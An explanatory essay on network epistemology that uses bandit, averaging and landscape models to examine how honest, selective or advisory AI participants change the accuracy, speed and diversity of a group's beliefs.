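# How AI agents in communities of inquirers change the accuracy of collective belief

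## How can the accuracy of a group's beliefs be modelled and measured?

Network epistemology is the study of how the pattern of communication in a group affects what its members come to believe. It belongs to social epistemology, the branch of philosophy concerned with how people pursue the truth with the help of others, and it borrows from economics, sociology and computer science. Its typical subject is a community of inquirers, such as scientists choosing between two theories, doctors deciding on a treatment, or citizens judging whether a vaccine is safe. Hardly anyone in such a community can check everything personally, so people rely on evidence that others produce, pass on or select for them.

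AI systems now produce, pass on, select and summarise evidence and opinions within groups of inquirers. A system that does any of these things is an AI participant. Its presence may change how likely the group is to reach the truth, how fast it gets there, and how divided it is along the way. These effects are hard to measure by observation alone, because the truth is often still in dispute and nobody can rerun a real community's history without the AI. Modellers therefore build small artificial communities. They set the truth in advance, let simulated inquirers look for it, and repeat the exercise thousands of times.

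### The bandit network model

Philosophers of science have mostly used a model developed by two economists, Bala and Goyal. Their paper *Learning from Neighbors* (working paper 1996, journal version 1998) models how people learn which action works best when each sees only their own results and those of their neighbours. One of its applications was a group of farmers trying a new crop. In *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007), the philosopher Kevin Zollman applied the model to scientists, and much later work builds on his version.

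The inquirers face a bandit problem, in which they choose between options whose unknown success rates can be learned only by trying them. Option A is the established treatment, which they all know works half the time. Option B is a new treatment with a success rate of either .5 + e or .5 − e, where e is a small number. The inquirers know these two possibilities but not which one is true. In most simulations, the modeller makes B the better option.

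Each inquirer starts with a randomly drawn credence, a degree of belief between 0 and 1, that B is better. In each round, every inquirer picks the option they currently think better, B if their credence is above .5 and A otherwise, and tries it n times. They report the number of successes, s, to their neighbours in the network, and everyone revises their credence using their own results and their neighbours'. Results from A change nobody's credence, because A's success rate is already known. An inquirer's belief can therefore change only if that inquirer or a neighbour is testing B, as O'Connor and Weatherall (2017) point out in *Scientific Polarization*.

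The revision follows Bayes' rule, which is easiest to see in odds (the credence divided by one minus the credence). If B is the better option, the chance of s successes and n − s failures in some particular order is .5 + e multiplied by itself s times, times .5 − e multiplied by itself n − s times. If B is the worse option, the two rates swap places. Dividing one chance by the other leaves a short formula:

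posterior odds = prior odds × ((.5 + e) / (.5 − e))^(2s − n)

The exponent, 2s − n, is the number of successes minus the number of failures. Michalski, Serwata and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal Network Epistemology*, write the same rule in terms of credences. They add up the trials of B, and the successes, across an inquirer and their neighbours before applying the rule.

Suppose e is .05, so that B succeeds either 55 or 45 per cent of the time. The ratio in the formula is then .55/.45, or about 1.22. An inquirer with a credence of .50 has odds of 1. Seven successes in ten trials give an exponent of 4, which raises the odds to about 2.23 and the credence to about .69. Four successes in ten give an exponent of −2, which lowers the credence to about .40. If the inquirer sees both batches, the total is 11 successes in 20 trials and the credence becomes about .60.

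Evidence this weak builds up slowly. An inquirer needs about 23 more successes than failures to go from .50 to .99 confidence that B is better. At a true success rate of .55, successes outnumber failures by only one in every ten trials on average, so this takes about 230 trials. Misleading results are common in the meantime. Even when B is better, a batch of ten trials has fewer than five successes about 26 per cent of the time, and a batch of a hundred has fewer than fifty about 13 per cent of the time. Much of what happens in these models depends on who hears about the misleading batches, and when.

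Inquirers in the model update only on reported results, which Bala and Goyal call "bounded Bayesian" learning. A full Bayesian would also learn from colleagues' choices, since a colleague who keeps using A has presumably seen evidence against B. Inquirers also take the action that looks best now, so they never try B merely to find out more about it. Bala and Goyal adopted both simplifications to keep the mathematics manageable and to isolate the effect of who observes whom.

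A second version of the model drops the assumption that B has only two possible success rates. *Conformity in Scientific Networks* (2018) describes beliefs as beta distributions, which are curves over all possible rates with two parameters, α and β. The expected success rate is α/(α + β). After s successes in n trials, the parameters become α + s and β + n − s. An inquirer who starts with α = β = 1 and sees seven successes in ten trials raises their expected rate from .5 to about .67. One who starts with α = β = 50 also expects a rate of .5, but the same ten trials raise it only to about .52. This version can therefore represent how stubborn an inquirer is separately from how strong their opinion is, which the simpler version cannot do with a single credence.

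A network's connectivity is the share of possible links between its members that exist. Ten inquirers, for example, can have at most 45 links among them. In a cycle, they form a ring and each exchanges results with two neighbours, which uses 10 links. In a wheel, nine of them form the ring and the tenth, at the hub, is linked to everyone, which uses 18. In the complete network, everyone exchanges results with everyone else, which uses all 45. No actual field looks like any of these idealized networks, but they let a modeller change the pattern of communication while holding everything else fixed.

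### Why a group can stop at the wrong answer

Zollman gives an example with four medical researchers, whose credences that a new treatment is better are .33, .49, .51 and .66. The two with credences above .5 test it. The treatment is in fact better, but each gets a mildly discouraging result, which has probability .4 if the treatment is better and .6 if it is worse. They share these results with the other two, and the four credences fall to about .18, .30, .32 and .46. Since nobody is now above .5, nobody tests the new treatment again, and no new result can correct the mistake. If the treatment is better, the chance of two such results is .4 × .4, or 16 per cent.

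Nobody in the story reasons badly or hides anything. If the most optimistic researcher had seen only her own result, her credence would have stayed at about .56, and she would have run another round of tests. This possibility explains the Zollman effect, the finding that in some bandit network models less connected groups reach the truth more often, though more slowly.

A group can get stuck wrongly favouring A, but not wrongly favouring B. If it wrongly settles on B, its members keep using B and getting data about it, so they eventually discover the error. If it wrongly settles on A, they stop getting the data about B that would correct them. Transient diversity protects a group from this mistake. It is disagreement that lasts long enough for rival options to be tested and then gives way to agreement. The disagreement has to last because a group that agrees too early may abandon the better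 option for good, and it has to end because some members are wrong for as long as it continues.

Even a very large population can abandon the better action. Bala and Goyal prove this for an infinite population in which everyone watches two immediate neighbours and the same small group of people, which they call the "Royal Family". Even if everyone initially favours the better action, there is a positive probability that a run of bad results in the Royal Family turns the whole population away from it.

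Both the trap and its permanence depend on inquirers having to act in order to learn, and on the old option being uninformative about the new one. If results about B arrived whatever people did, as weather records do, a group that had given up on B could still discover its mistake. Zollman acknowledges that treating the old option as well understood is a substantive assumption. It seems to fit a new drug competing with a standard one, but it is a poor description of a dispute between two theories that the same experiment can test.

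### Averaging opinions

The other main family of models does not include experiments. In DeGroot averaging, named after the statistician Morris DeGroot, each person's next opinion is a weighted average of the opinions they hear and, usually, their own current opinion. People start with some private information and get no new evidence from the world after that.

In a simple example, two analysts, Ann and Ben, estimate the same unknown quantity. Ann starts at 90 and Ben at 30. In each round, both replace their estimate with a weighted average of the two current estimates. Ann gives her own a weight of three quarters and Ben's a quarter, while Ben weighs the two equally. After one round Ann is at 75 and Ben at 60. After two they are at 71.25 and 67.5, and they eventually converge on 70. This is two thirds of Ann's starting estimate plus one third of Ben's. Ann has twice Ben's influence because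 she gives his estimate half the weight he gives hers.

If Ann's and Ben's estimates were equally reliable, the best way to combine them would have been the plain average, 60, rather than the 70 they agreed on. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) defines the learning gap as the distance between the opinion a group finally shares and the one it would hold if all private information were pooled perfectly. For Ann and Ben, the gap is 10. It measures how well a group uses its information, which is slightly different from whether the group is right. If the true quantity were 75, their consensus of 70 would, by luck, be closer to it than 60.

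The same paper states the rule for any number of people. A table of weights records how much each person listens to each other person, with each row adding up to one. Multiplying the current opinions by the table gives the next round's opinions. Everyone converges on a single opinion if influence can travel, directly or through intermediaries, from anyone to anyone else, and opinions do not cycle forever.

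Averaging treats repeated information as though it were new. Ben's second-round opinion already contains Ann's first-round one, so Ann counts her own earlier opinion again when she listens to him. Zollman notes in *Beliefs and Social Networks*, a later survey of the field, that this double counting gives too much weight to people with many connections. Averaging can also waste evidence. Suppose that two inquirers each begin with a credence of .50 and separately see seven successes in ten trials of B, with e at .05. Each now has a credence of .69. Averaging their credences leaves both at .69, but sharing their results gives them 14 successes in 20 trials and moves both to about .83. An AI that passes on conclusions may therefore affect a group quite differently from one that passes on data.

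DeGroot averaging partly describes how real people revise their beliefs. In *Learning in Canonical Networks*, subjects made a guess from a private signal, then saw their neighbours' guesses and revised their own over several rounds. A network containing a Royal Family was more likely to sustain a wrong consensus, and a network of loosely linked clusters was more likely to keep its disagreements. Both results fit DeGroot averaging. Zollman's survey reports two other experiments in which group estimates leaned towards the first guesses of well-connected people, as averaging predicts. It also reports one in which the outcomes in two networks did not fit the rule, and another in which a sparser network did better than the complete one, which the rule does not predict.

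In a third family, landscape models, inquirers face hundreds or thousands of options arranged in a space, and the difficulty is finding the good ones. *Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science* (2026) simulates scientists whose research strategies are strings of interdependent decisions. From time to time, each scientist looks at their neighbours and copies the most successful one's whole strategy if it is better than their own.

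### Measuring accuracy, speed and division

The most common measure of accuracy in bandit models is the share of runs in which the group reaches the true belief. Zollman ran each of his main networks 10,000 times. He counted a run as a failure once everyone preferred A, and as a success once everyone's credence in B had passed .9999. O'Connor and Weatherall, like many others, use .99. The resulting percentages are informative only for comparing two networks, or the same network with and without some participant, under the same settings. They don't estimate how often real scientists get things right, and Zollman warns that a modeller can shift them at will by changing the payoffs of the two options.

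Average credence is more useful for people who never run tests themselves. *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner, 2018) adds policy makers to the model. They listen to scientists and update their beliefs in the same way, but produce no evidence and influence nobody. The paper reports the policy makers' average credence in the truth at the moment when the scientists have settled on it. However, an average can hide how beliefs are distributed. Ten people with a credence of .50 have the same average as five at .99 and five at .01, but the two groups would behave very differently.

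Speed is the number of rounds until the group agrees, and the measured speed depends on which runs the modeller includes. Zollman averages only the runs that succeeded, so his times measure how long groups take to reach the truth but not how quickly they can settle on a false belief. He notes that how much accuracy is worth giving up for speed depends on the case. During an epidemic, a somewhat less reliable answer next month may be more useful than a better one in five years. Michalski and colleagues, whose networks change as contacts form and lapse, also had to allow for simulations that end without agreement, which seldom happens in fixed networks.

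Polarization is a lasting split in which subgroups hold opposed beliefs and no longer influence each other. O'Connor and Weatherall produce it by making inquirers discount evidence from people whose credences are far from their own. They call a run polarized when some members have a credence above .99 and the rest sit at .5 or below, too far away to be influenced by the believers' evidence. Across all the settings they tried, 40 per cent of runs ended in true consensus, 10 per cent in false consensus and 50 per cent in polarization. The rate of false consensus alone therefore understates error, because in the polarized runs at least one member stayed permanently attached to the worse theory. Their definition counts a run as polarized whether it ends with a lone hold-out or an even split.

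Disagreement needs to be defined carefully when inquirers hold whole theories. *Can Network Models of Science Do Without Pluralist Agents?* (Hallgren, Hyland and Albarracin, 2026) simulates chemists who weigh the old phlogiston theory of combustion against the oxygen theory. Eight of them observe only how much gas a burning substance takes up, and eight observe only how its mass changes. When the two groups exchange only their predictions, the gas observers come to prefer phlogiston and the mass observers oxygen. When they also share how strongly they favour each theory, both groups come to prefer oxygen.

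In a control simulation, agents kept a single running estimate and had no rival theories, yet a gap remained between the two groups' predictions. Such a gap therefore does not prove that people hold opposed theories. For this reason, Hallgren and colleagues report separately which theory people favour, how far apart their predictions are, and how accurate those predictions are. The distinction matters for AI systems that summarise a field, because a summary may bring people's predictions closer together while leaving their explanations as far apart as before.

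### Where an AI fits in

An AI in these models can have different habits and positions. An honest participant gathers evidence without bias and shares all of it. A biased participant's results lean towards one answer whatever the truth is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Epistemology* describes a model by Bennett Holman and Justin Bruner in which one biased agent shares only fraudulent evidence for the inferior theory. A participant can also be biased without fraud, for example by using a badly calibrated instrument. A selective participant shares genuine results, but only those that favour one answer.

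Selection deserves its own category because it can change what a listener believes even when every reported number is real. Suppose three laboratories test B and get 6, 7 and 4 successes in ten. Someone who starts at .50 moves to .69 after hearing all three results, but to .40 after hearing only the last. In all three categories, the harm or benefit depends on what listeners assume. The update formula treats each report as an ordinary draw from the world, but a listener who knew about the bias or selection could correct for it.

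An AI's position in the network may be that of an experimenter, a relay or a selector. An experimenter runs tests or analyses and reports the results. The system in *Hypothesis Hunting with Evolving Networks of Autonomous Scientific Agents* (2025), for example, is a network of research agents built on large language models that generate findings, criticise one another's and refine them. In a bandit model, an experimenter is just another member of the network. A relay gathers no evidence itself but passes on what others have found, which adds links to the network. A perfect relay that served everyone in a cycle would give each of them the information they would have had in the complete network. A selector decides which findings reach whom. The propagandist in Weatherall and colleagues' model is a selector who observes every scientist and speaks to every policy maker.

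An aggregator combines the group's opinions into one answer and returns it to the group. Acemoglu and colleagues model it as an extra node in a DeGroot network, with its own weights on the people it learns from. An adviser recommends what to believe or what to try next. In a bandit model, advice matters even when it contains no evidence, because it can change who tests B and therefore what evidence the group gets. A single chatbot can act as a selector when it searches the literature and leaves out most of it, an aggregator when it summarises the rest, and an adviser when it suggests an experiment.

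Only the recent models among these include AI. Bala and Goyal wrote about farmers and consumers, Zollman about scientists, and Weatherall and colleagues about the tobacco industry. Treating an agent in their models as an AI is an interpretation that needs support from outside the model. For example, the bandit model assumes that each inquirer's results are independent of everyone else's once the truth is fixed, but ten laboratories that use the same AI to analyse their data may all make the same mistake. The model also assumes that people treat reports from all sources alike. Whether people treat an AI's output like other reports is an empirical question, and philosophers disagree about whether they should. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a dispute over whether such output counts as testimony at all, since testimony usually comes from a speaker who is responsible for it.

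Opinions also differ on how much the models show about human communities. Šešelja's *Exploring Scientific Inquiry via Agent-Based Modeling* classes most of them as theoretical abstractions whose function is mainly exploratory. Weatherall and colleagues claim more for their model, which they say gives "how-potentially" information, meaning that it describes a process realistic enough to occur in fact. They base this claim on the tobacco companies' internal documents, which show that the industry did promote favourable studies selectively. Using the model's industry agent to represent a chatbot would require comparable evidence, namely measurements of which findings the chatbot leaves out and how far its users allow for the omission.

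## Can an honest AI that shares all its results make a group less accurate?

A group usually benefits from an honest participant. In the bandit network model, however, an accurate report of an unlucky result can lead a group to settle on the worse option, because everyone hears it. How serious this risk is depends mostly on how hard the question is and on whether anyone keeps testing an option after it has given poor results.

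### The Zollman effect

Zollman compared the cycle, the wheel and the complete network in a case where B succeeds only 50.1 per cent of the time. With ten inquirers who each run a thousand trials per round, the group reaches the truth in about 97 per cent of runs in the cycle and about 89 per cent in the complete network. The wheel's accuracy falls between the two. The complete network is the fastest, followed by the wheel and then the cycle. Adding members speeds up a complete network, because everyone gets more data each round, but it slows a cycle or a wheel.

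Zollman tested whether the wheel does poorly because its hub's bad luck reaches everyone. He ran every possible network of three to six people 10,000 times each. Among the six-person networks, the share of possible links that existed predicted success better than any other common measure, while inequality in the number of links did not correlate with success. In this model, then, an AI at the centre of a group does harm by adding links, and its central position makes no further difference.

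To see how the failures come about, Zollman also compared a hundred runs of the complete six-person network with a hundred runs of the most reliable one. After disappointing results for B, about four times as many people changed their choice in the complete network as in the reliable one. When only one person was still testing B, that person was almost three times as likely to give up in the next round if the network was complete. Sparse networks confine a bad result to a few people, and the rest keep producing the data that can correct it.

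Sparse networks also limit the spread of good results, which makes them slow. In four of the five most reliable six-person networks, removing any link would split the group in two. The five fastest had all or nearly all possible links. Across all the six-person networks, success rates ranged from about 80 to 90 per cent, and average times from a few hundred rounds to more than a thousand. This trade-off between reliability and speed exists only when B is the better option, because when A is better, extra links get the group to A sooner.

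The three networks rank in the same order in the beta-distribution version of the model, where both success rates are unknown. Zollman concluded from this version that transient diversity protects a group, and that sparse communication is only one way to get it.

The history of peptic ulcers shows how a widely shared result can mislead a field. In 1954 the gastroenterologist Palmer examined biopsies from more than 1,000 patients, found no bacteria living in the stomach, and attributed earlier sightings to contamination. Palmer had used a stain that shows the relevant bacterium poorly, but most researchers dropped the bacterial theory and worked on stomach acid. Robin Warren and Barry Marshall revived the theory some three decades later and won a Nobel Prize for it. Palmer seems to have been honest, and the study did harm because so many people read and believed it. The parallel with the model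 is imperfect because the error came from the method and not from chance, so a larger study with the same stain would have misled people just as badly.

### Adding an honest AI to a small group

Suppose e is .05, so B succeeds 55 per cent of the time, and an AI joins three people as an ordinary experimenter. The AI's credence that B is better is .60, and the people's are .55, .60 and .65. All four therefore test B, ten times each. Each person gets five successes, which changes nobody's credence under the update formula. The AI gets three successes and reports this accurately to everyone.

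Three successes and seven failures divide each member's odds by 1.22 four times, or by about 2.23 in all. The people's probabilities fall to about .35, .40 and .45, and the AI's falls to .40. All four now prefer A, so they stop testing B and nothing can correct the mistake. When B is better, ten trials produce three or fewer successes about one time in ten.

Now suppose the AI's report had reached only the person at .55. The other two would have stayed at .60 and .65 and kept testing. Their next twenty trials would have had a 41 per cent chance of including at least twelve successes, enough to bring their colleague back to B.

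A fourth human with the same results would have done the same damage. An AI may differ from a human in its reach and in the size of the studies it can run, and these have opposing effects. The table shows the chance that all three people have stopped testing B after one round, calculated from the update formula and the binomial distribution. Each person runs ten trials, as before. The people hear nothing from one another in the middle column, and everyone shares everything in the right-hand column.

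| Trials in the AI's study | People hear only the AI | Everyone hears everyone |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.3% | 14% |
| 10 | 3.4% | 13% |
| 100 | 5.7% | 8% |
| 1,000 | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |

When people already pool their results, the AI only adds data, and the risk falls as its study grows. When they work separately, a small study raises the risk more than tenfold, because the same unlucky result can now help mislead all three people, who would otherwise have to be misled independently. A study of 100 trials is even worse, because it outweighs each person's own ten trials. All three are in effect acting on one study, which has fewer than fifty successes about 13 per cent of the time. A study of 1,000 trials is almost never that misleading, so sharing it lowers the risk.

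The table covers only one round, and it doesn't show that people do best alone. The person who starts at .55 has a 26 per cent chance of giving up on B after the first round, and without colleagues they would never learn of the mistake. Sparse networks do well in Zollman's simulations because they are connected, so news of B's successes eventually reaches those who gave up.

### When the effect disappears

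Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, reran Zollman's simulations over a much wider range of settings. They varied B's success rate from .501 to .7, the number of inquirers from 4 to 100, and the number of trials per round from 1 to several thousand. For each combination, they compared the cycle with the complete network in at least 10,000 runs.

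With ten inquirers and a thousand trials each, the cycle's advantage is below two percentage points when B succeeds 51 per cent of the time, and zero from 52.5 per cent upwards. The cycle helps by containing misleading studies, which become rarer as B's success rate rises. A thousand-trial study makes B look worse than A if it has fewer than 500 successes. The chance of this is about 46 per cent when B's success rate is 50.1 per cent, about 25 per cent when it is 51 per cent, and about 5 per cent when it is 52.5 per cent.

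Community size has a similar effect. At the success rate of .501 that Zollman used, a complete network of 100 inquirers reaches the truth in 99.12 per cent of runs, and a cycle of the same size reaches it in every run. The complete network takes 20 rounds on average, while the cycle takes 1,977. Few communities would wait about a hundred times longer to remove an error rate of less than one per cent.

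Smaller batches make the cycle's advantage larger. Rosenstock and colleagues point out that inquirers need about the same total amount of data to settle on a belief however it is divided. With small batches they revise their beliefs more often, and at each revision a short unlucky run can end the testing. An AI that posts results as they come in, releasing a thousand trials as a hundred reports of ten, therefore gives the group a hundred chances to give up on B too early, while one that releases them all together gives it a single chance, based on much better evidence.

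Zollman wrote that the order of the three networks is the same for all parameter settings. Rosenstock and colleagues never saw the order reverse either, and they acknowledge that a difference too small for their simulations to detect may remain. They disagree with Zollman about how much the effect matters. They think people should worry less about over-communication in real science, because the effect occurs only in a small region of parameter settings and nobody knows which real communities, if any, resemble it. In an earlier preprint of the paper, Rosenstock, O'Connor and Bruner (2016) put this more strongly and called decreasing connectivity "a robustly poor recommendation". Decreasing connectivity can even do harm, since better connected groups do better in models with a persistently biased member.

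Their argument is a convincing case against general advice to communicate less, but a weaker reason to think the effect is rare. Even if the effect occurs in only a small share of the parameter settings, it could occur in a larger share of real questions, because the questions that still occupy researchers after years of work are presumably hard. Evidence from outside the bandit model also suggests that the effect depends on difficulty. Zollman's survey of the field cites several experiments in which people searched for good solutions in a landscape of options, and limiting information sometimes helped the group by making its members' behaviour more diverse. *Collective Cognition in Hybrid Groups* (2026), a review of research relevant to mixed groups of people and AI, likewise reports that dense networks do best when the landscape is smooth and sparser ones do better as it becomes more rugged.

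The results are mostly reassuring for an AI that runs large studies, but how large they must be depends on the difference the AI is trying to detect. To keep the chance of a misleading study below 5 per cent, the AI needs about 270 trials if B succeeds 55 per cent of the time, and about 680,000 if B succeeds 50.1 per cent of the time. The required number grows with the inverse square of the difference, so a difference fifty times smaller takes 2,500 times as many trials. An AI may be able to run that many simulations or go through that many existing records, but it can't run a clinical trial with that many patients. Larger studies also reduce only chance errors, so they would not have fixed the problem with Palmer's stain.

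### Short-sighted learners who see everything

*Bandit Social Learning* (Banihashem, Hajiaghayi and colleagues, 2023) proves that a big group isn't always safe, at least when people join one at a time, despite what the simulations with 100 inquirers might suggest. Its motivating example is customers on a review site. Each of T people arrives, sees all earlier results, tries one of two options once, and leaves. Nobody knows either success rate. The rates differ by Δ, and the first person already has N₀ results for each option. An honest AI relay would give people the same full access to past results.

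If people choose the option with the higher average so far, there is a chance that none of them ever tries the better option. This chance is at least a constant times 1/√N₀ when Δ is small compared with 1/√N₀ and neither success rate is close to 0 or 1. It does not shrink as T grows, so a million customers would all miss the better option about as often as a thousand would.

The proof combines two independent chance events. The better option's early results are somewhat low, and the worse option's running average never falls to that level. Suppose the better option has a true success rate of .55 but starts with three successes in ten, while the worse option has a true rate of .50 and starts with five in ten. Everyone then chooses the worse option. Its average fluctuates around .50 and will probably never drop to .30, so nobody has a reason to try the better option again, and the better option's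 average stays at .30.

Group size helps in the simulations by Rosenstock and colleagues because the inquirers start with varied beliefs and all act at once. Of a hundred inquirers with credences scattered between 0 and 1, about fifty test B in the first round, and together they produce about 50,000 trials before anyone can give up. Size doesn't help in *Bandit Social Learning* because everyone works from the same early results, and each newcomer adds data only about the option that already looks better. A field whose members all take their starting beliefs from the same AI summary would be closer to that model, however many members it had. *Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science* simulates a related loss of diversity, through shared research advice.

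Banihashem and colleagues then ask what happens if people score uncertain options more generously. An optimist of degree η scores each option by its average plus √(η/n), where n is the number of results so far for that option, so the bonus shrinks as data accumulate. In the example, with η = 1, the better option's score is .30 + √(1/10), or about .616. The other option starts with a higher score, but if its average stays at .50, its score falls below .616 once it has 75 results. The next optimist then goes back to the better option.

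Moderate optimism does not always work. If the better option had started with one success in ten, its score would have been about .416, and an optimist of degree 1 would probably never have returned to it. The theorems measure a group's performance by its regret, the total success it can expect to lose compared with always using the better option. For any fixed η, the chance of complete failure is at least of the order of e^(−cη) for some constant c, so regret grows in proportion to T. For a group of optimists, the part of the regret that grows with T also shrinks exponentially as η increases. The average loss per person therefore approaches zero if η grows with T, however slowly. The best possible algorithms have regret that grows only with log T, and to match them, η must also grow roughly with log T. Pessimists, who subtract the bonus instead of adding it, do no better than people who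 go by the plain average.

Only some of the group need to be optimists. If each person is one with probability q, the part of the regret bound that grows with T stays the same, and the other part, which is proportional to η/Δ, becomes 1/q times as large. With one optimist in twenty, this second part is twenty times as large, but it still doesn't grow with the number of people who arrive. The optimists supply enough results about the better option to convince everyone else, including the pessimists. An AI that made one choice in twenty, at irregular intervals, could act as the optimist in an otherwise short-sighted group.

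### Less communication, stubborn members or an AI that explores

Communicating less is an odd remedy because, as Rosenstock and colleagues remark, it means sharing less data just when good data are hard to get. It also takes a great deal of time, and an AI meant to keep everyone informed would have to work against that purpose. In a milder form, the AI would hold back small preliminary results until it had enough of them, and then share them all. Rosenstock and colleagues suggest something similar when they recommend requiring more data before it counts for or against a theory.

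A group with stubborn members can share all its data and still keep testing B. In the beta-distribution version of the model, consider two people who both expect B to succeed 55 per cent of the time. The first has parameters 5.5 and 4.5, and the second, who is more stubborn, has 55 and 45. Both see the 40 trials from the worked example, with 18 successes. The first person's estimate falls to .47, which is below A's rate of .50, so this person gives up on B. The second person's estimate falls only to .52, so this person keeps testing B.

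When Zollman gave the members of seven-person groups very strong initial opinions, the networks' ranking by reliability reversed, and the complete network became the most reliable. Stubborn people need a lot of evidence before they change their minds, and the complete network supplies it. In the cycle, they often still disagreed after 10,000 rounds, which he counted as failure. Stubbornness and sparse communication can each protect a group, but together they prolong disagreement until it is no longer transient. Stubbornness also helps only if some of the stubborn people happen to favour the better option, which a group cannot arrange in advance.

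Deliberate exploration does not depend on anyone's opinions. In a model by Erich Kummerfeld and Zollman, which Rosenstock and colleagues describe and re-examine, each of eight inquirers usually takes the option with the best record but tries the other with a small probability ε. The cycle earns more on average than the complete network when ε is low, but less when ε is high. So if exploration is guaranteed, there is no longer any reason to restrict communication. Rosenstock and colleagues compared ε = .05 with ε = .35 and found that in both cases the gap between the networks shrinks as the better option becomes easier to recognise.

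In the worked example, the four credences after the unlucky first round are about .35, .40, .45 and .40, so everyone prefers A. Suppose the AI nevertheless runs ten more trials of B in each round and shares the results. Six successes in the next ten would raise the most hopeful person's credence from .45 to about .55, and B has a 50 per cent chance of producing at least six. If there are fewer, there is another chance in the next round. Because the AI keeps testing B whatever anyone believes, the group can no longer be stuck for good.

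This protection can reduce the number of successes. If B is really the worse option, with a success rate of .45, ten trials of B produce, on average, half a success fewer than ten trials of A. That loss may be trivial in a simulation but unacceptable in a hospital, where doctors should not give patients a treatment they believe to be inferior. The AI could reduce the loss by exploring less as evidence accumulates. Zollman's survey describes exploration as a kind of public good, because the explorer bears the losses while the whole group benefits. Individuals therefore tend to explore too little. A funding agency or research institute could assign the job to an AI, which has no career to protect, but the agency or institute would have to pay for trials that look like a waste of money at the time.

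Of the three remedies, exploration by the AI seems best where tests are cheap and harmless, since it keeps the advantages of full sharing and lets the group correct the error. But the AI has to be designed to explore. *Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments* (2026) reviews earlier tests in which language models did not reliably explore in bandit problems unless the prompt led them to, for instance through a request for step-by-step reasoning. Models built for reasoning explored much as people do when success rates stayed fixed, but did worse when the rates changed. The results also varied considerably between model generations, so anyone who wants an AI to explore would have to test the specific model they use.

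## What happens when many researchers take advice from the same AI?

A researcher who asks an AI what to try next may well benefit from the advice. But if everyone consults the same system, they may all start working the same way, and the group may lose the transient diversity that keeps it from settling on a belief too early.

### The monoculture argument

Messeri and Crockett (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research*, compare this danger to monoculture in farming. Planting a single crop is more efficient, but one pest can destroy the whole field. They argue that a science dominated by one approach likewise produces more but is more vulnerable to a shared error. This is often called an epistemic monoculture, and Messeri and Crockett distinguish two forms of it.

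A monoculture of knowing develops when researchers favour the questions and methods that suit their AI tools. Something similar happened in social science when online studies became popular. Self-report questionnaires became more common than measures of actual behaviour because questionnaires are easy to put online. A monoculture of knowers develops when a single standpoint replaces many. This can happen when researchers replace human participants with simulated ones, which reflect the outlook of the AI's developers and training data.

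Researchers may not notice either change. Messeri and Crockett describe an "illusion of exploratory breadth", in which scientists believe they are exploring every testable hypothesis but are exploring only those they can test with AI. The people who build a tool also make dozens or even hundreds of judgements, for example about training data, that later users never see. Many teams can therefore inherit the same questionable judgement without knowing anyone made it.

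Their evidence comes largely from psychology. For example, people who search the internet for explanations tend to overestimate how much they know on their own. This makes individual overconfidence plausible, but it doesn't show that whole fields become narrower or do worse as a result. Field data would be needed to show that they become narrower, and a field that converges on a good method may be better off.

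### Research strategies as a landscape

In *Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science*, Fazelpour, O'Brien and Rubin use a simulation to find out when convergence does harm. Each research strategy in the simulation is a list of yes-or-no choices, and its value depends on how those choices combine. Modellers call this an NK landscape, where N is the number of choices and K is the number of other choices that affect what each one contributes.

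Suppose a team developing a drug has three choices: whether to use a new screening program, whether to favour stable compounds, and whether to give the drug by injection. With 1 for yes and 0 for no, there are eight strategies, from 000 to 111. Each choice contributes a number between 0 and 1, and the strategy's value is the average of the three. If K is 0, the team can settle each choice separately, but if K is 2, every contribution depends on all three choices. At 000 the contributions might be .7, .6 and .5, which average .60. Adopting the new screening program might lower the first contribution to .2 and the second to .5, because the program handles the team's compounds badly, and the average would fall to .40. The table gives made-up values for all eight strategies.

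| First two choices | Pill (third choice 0) | Injection (third choice 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 00 | .60 | .45 |
| 10 | .40 | .70 |
| 01 | .30 | .55 |
| 11 | .50 | .90 |

A team at 000 is on a local peak. Any single change makes its strategy worse, although 111 is much better than 000.

The simulation has 20 choices, which makes just over a million possible strategies, and in the main results each choice depends on nine others (K = 9). The AI can advise only on ten "computational" choices, such as how to analyse data. The other ten might include how to allow for patients who skip their medicine. The modellers vary modularity, which is the share of dependencies that stay within the same half of the problem, counting each choice's dependence on itself. At a modularity of 1, the halves are separate problems. With K at 9, a modularity of .8 means that on average eight of a choice's ten dependencies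 lie in its own half and two in the other.

A hundred agents, each representing a research team, start with random strategies in a random network. In each round, a team has a 10 per cent chance of looking at its neighbours and copying the best strategy among them. Otherwise it either asks the AI, with a probability called the use rate, or explores alone by changing one randomly selected choice within its expertise, which covers 5, 10 or 15 of the 20 choices. It accepts a change only if its strategy improves, but a rejected change still uses up the round. A team explores alone in about 45 of every 100 rounds at a use rate of 50 per cent, and in about 11 at 87.5 per cent, the highest rate tested.

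The modellers ran each setting 1,000 times and compared communities that were identical except for access to the AI. They recorded the average value of the teams' strategies. To measure diversity, they counted the choices on which two teams differed, averaged that number over all pairs, and summed the averages over the rounds. Nearly every community settled on a single strategy within 100 rounds, so the AI could affect how soon the teams agreed and how good their strategy was, but it rarely affected whether they agreed.

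This model measures the quality of solutions, not the truth of beliefs. Every team knows exactly how good its strategy is and how any proposed change would affect it, so an unlucky result can't mislead a team the way it can mislead inquirers in a bandit model. A community in this model fails only because nobody finds the better strategy.

### When uniform advice helps and when it harms

In the basic version, the AI tells everyone who asks to adopt the ten computational choices of the team that is currently doing best. This advice reliably improves the final result when modularity is .8 or more and teams use the AI at low to moderate rates. When modularity is .7 or less, the advice has negligible benefits at best and does harm at high use rates. Diversity falls in all settings, by about 25 per cent on average.

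Diversity falls most when modularity is high, which is also when the advice helps most. The teams then agree sooner because the AI has directed them to something good. When modularity is low, they lose less diversity, but the advice does not help them. A loss of diversity in a real field would therefore not be enough to show that AI was harming it.

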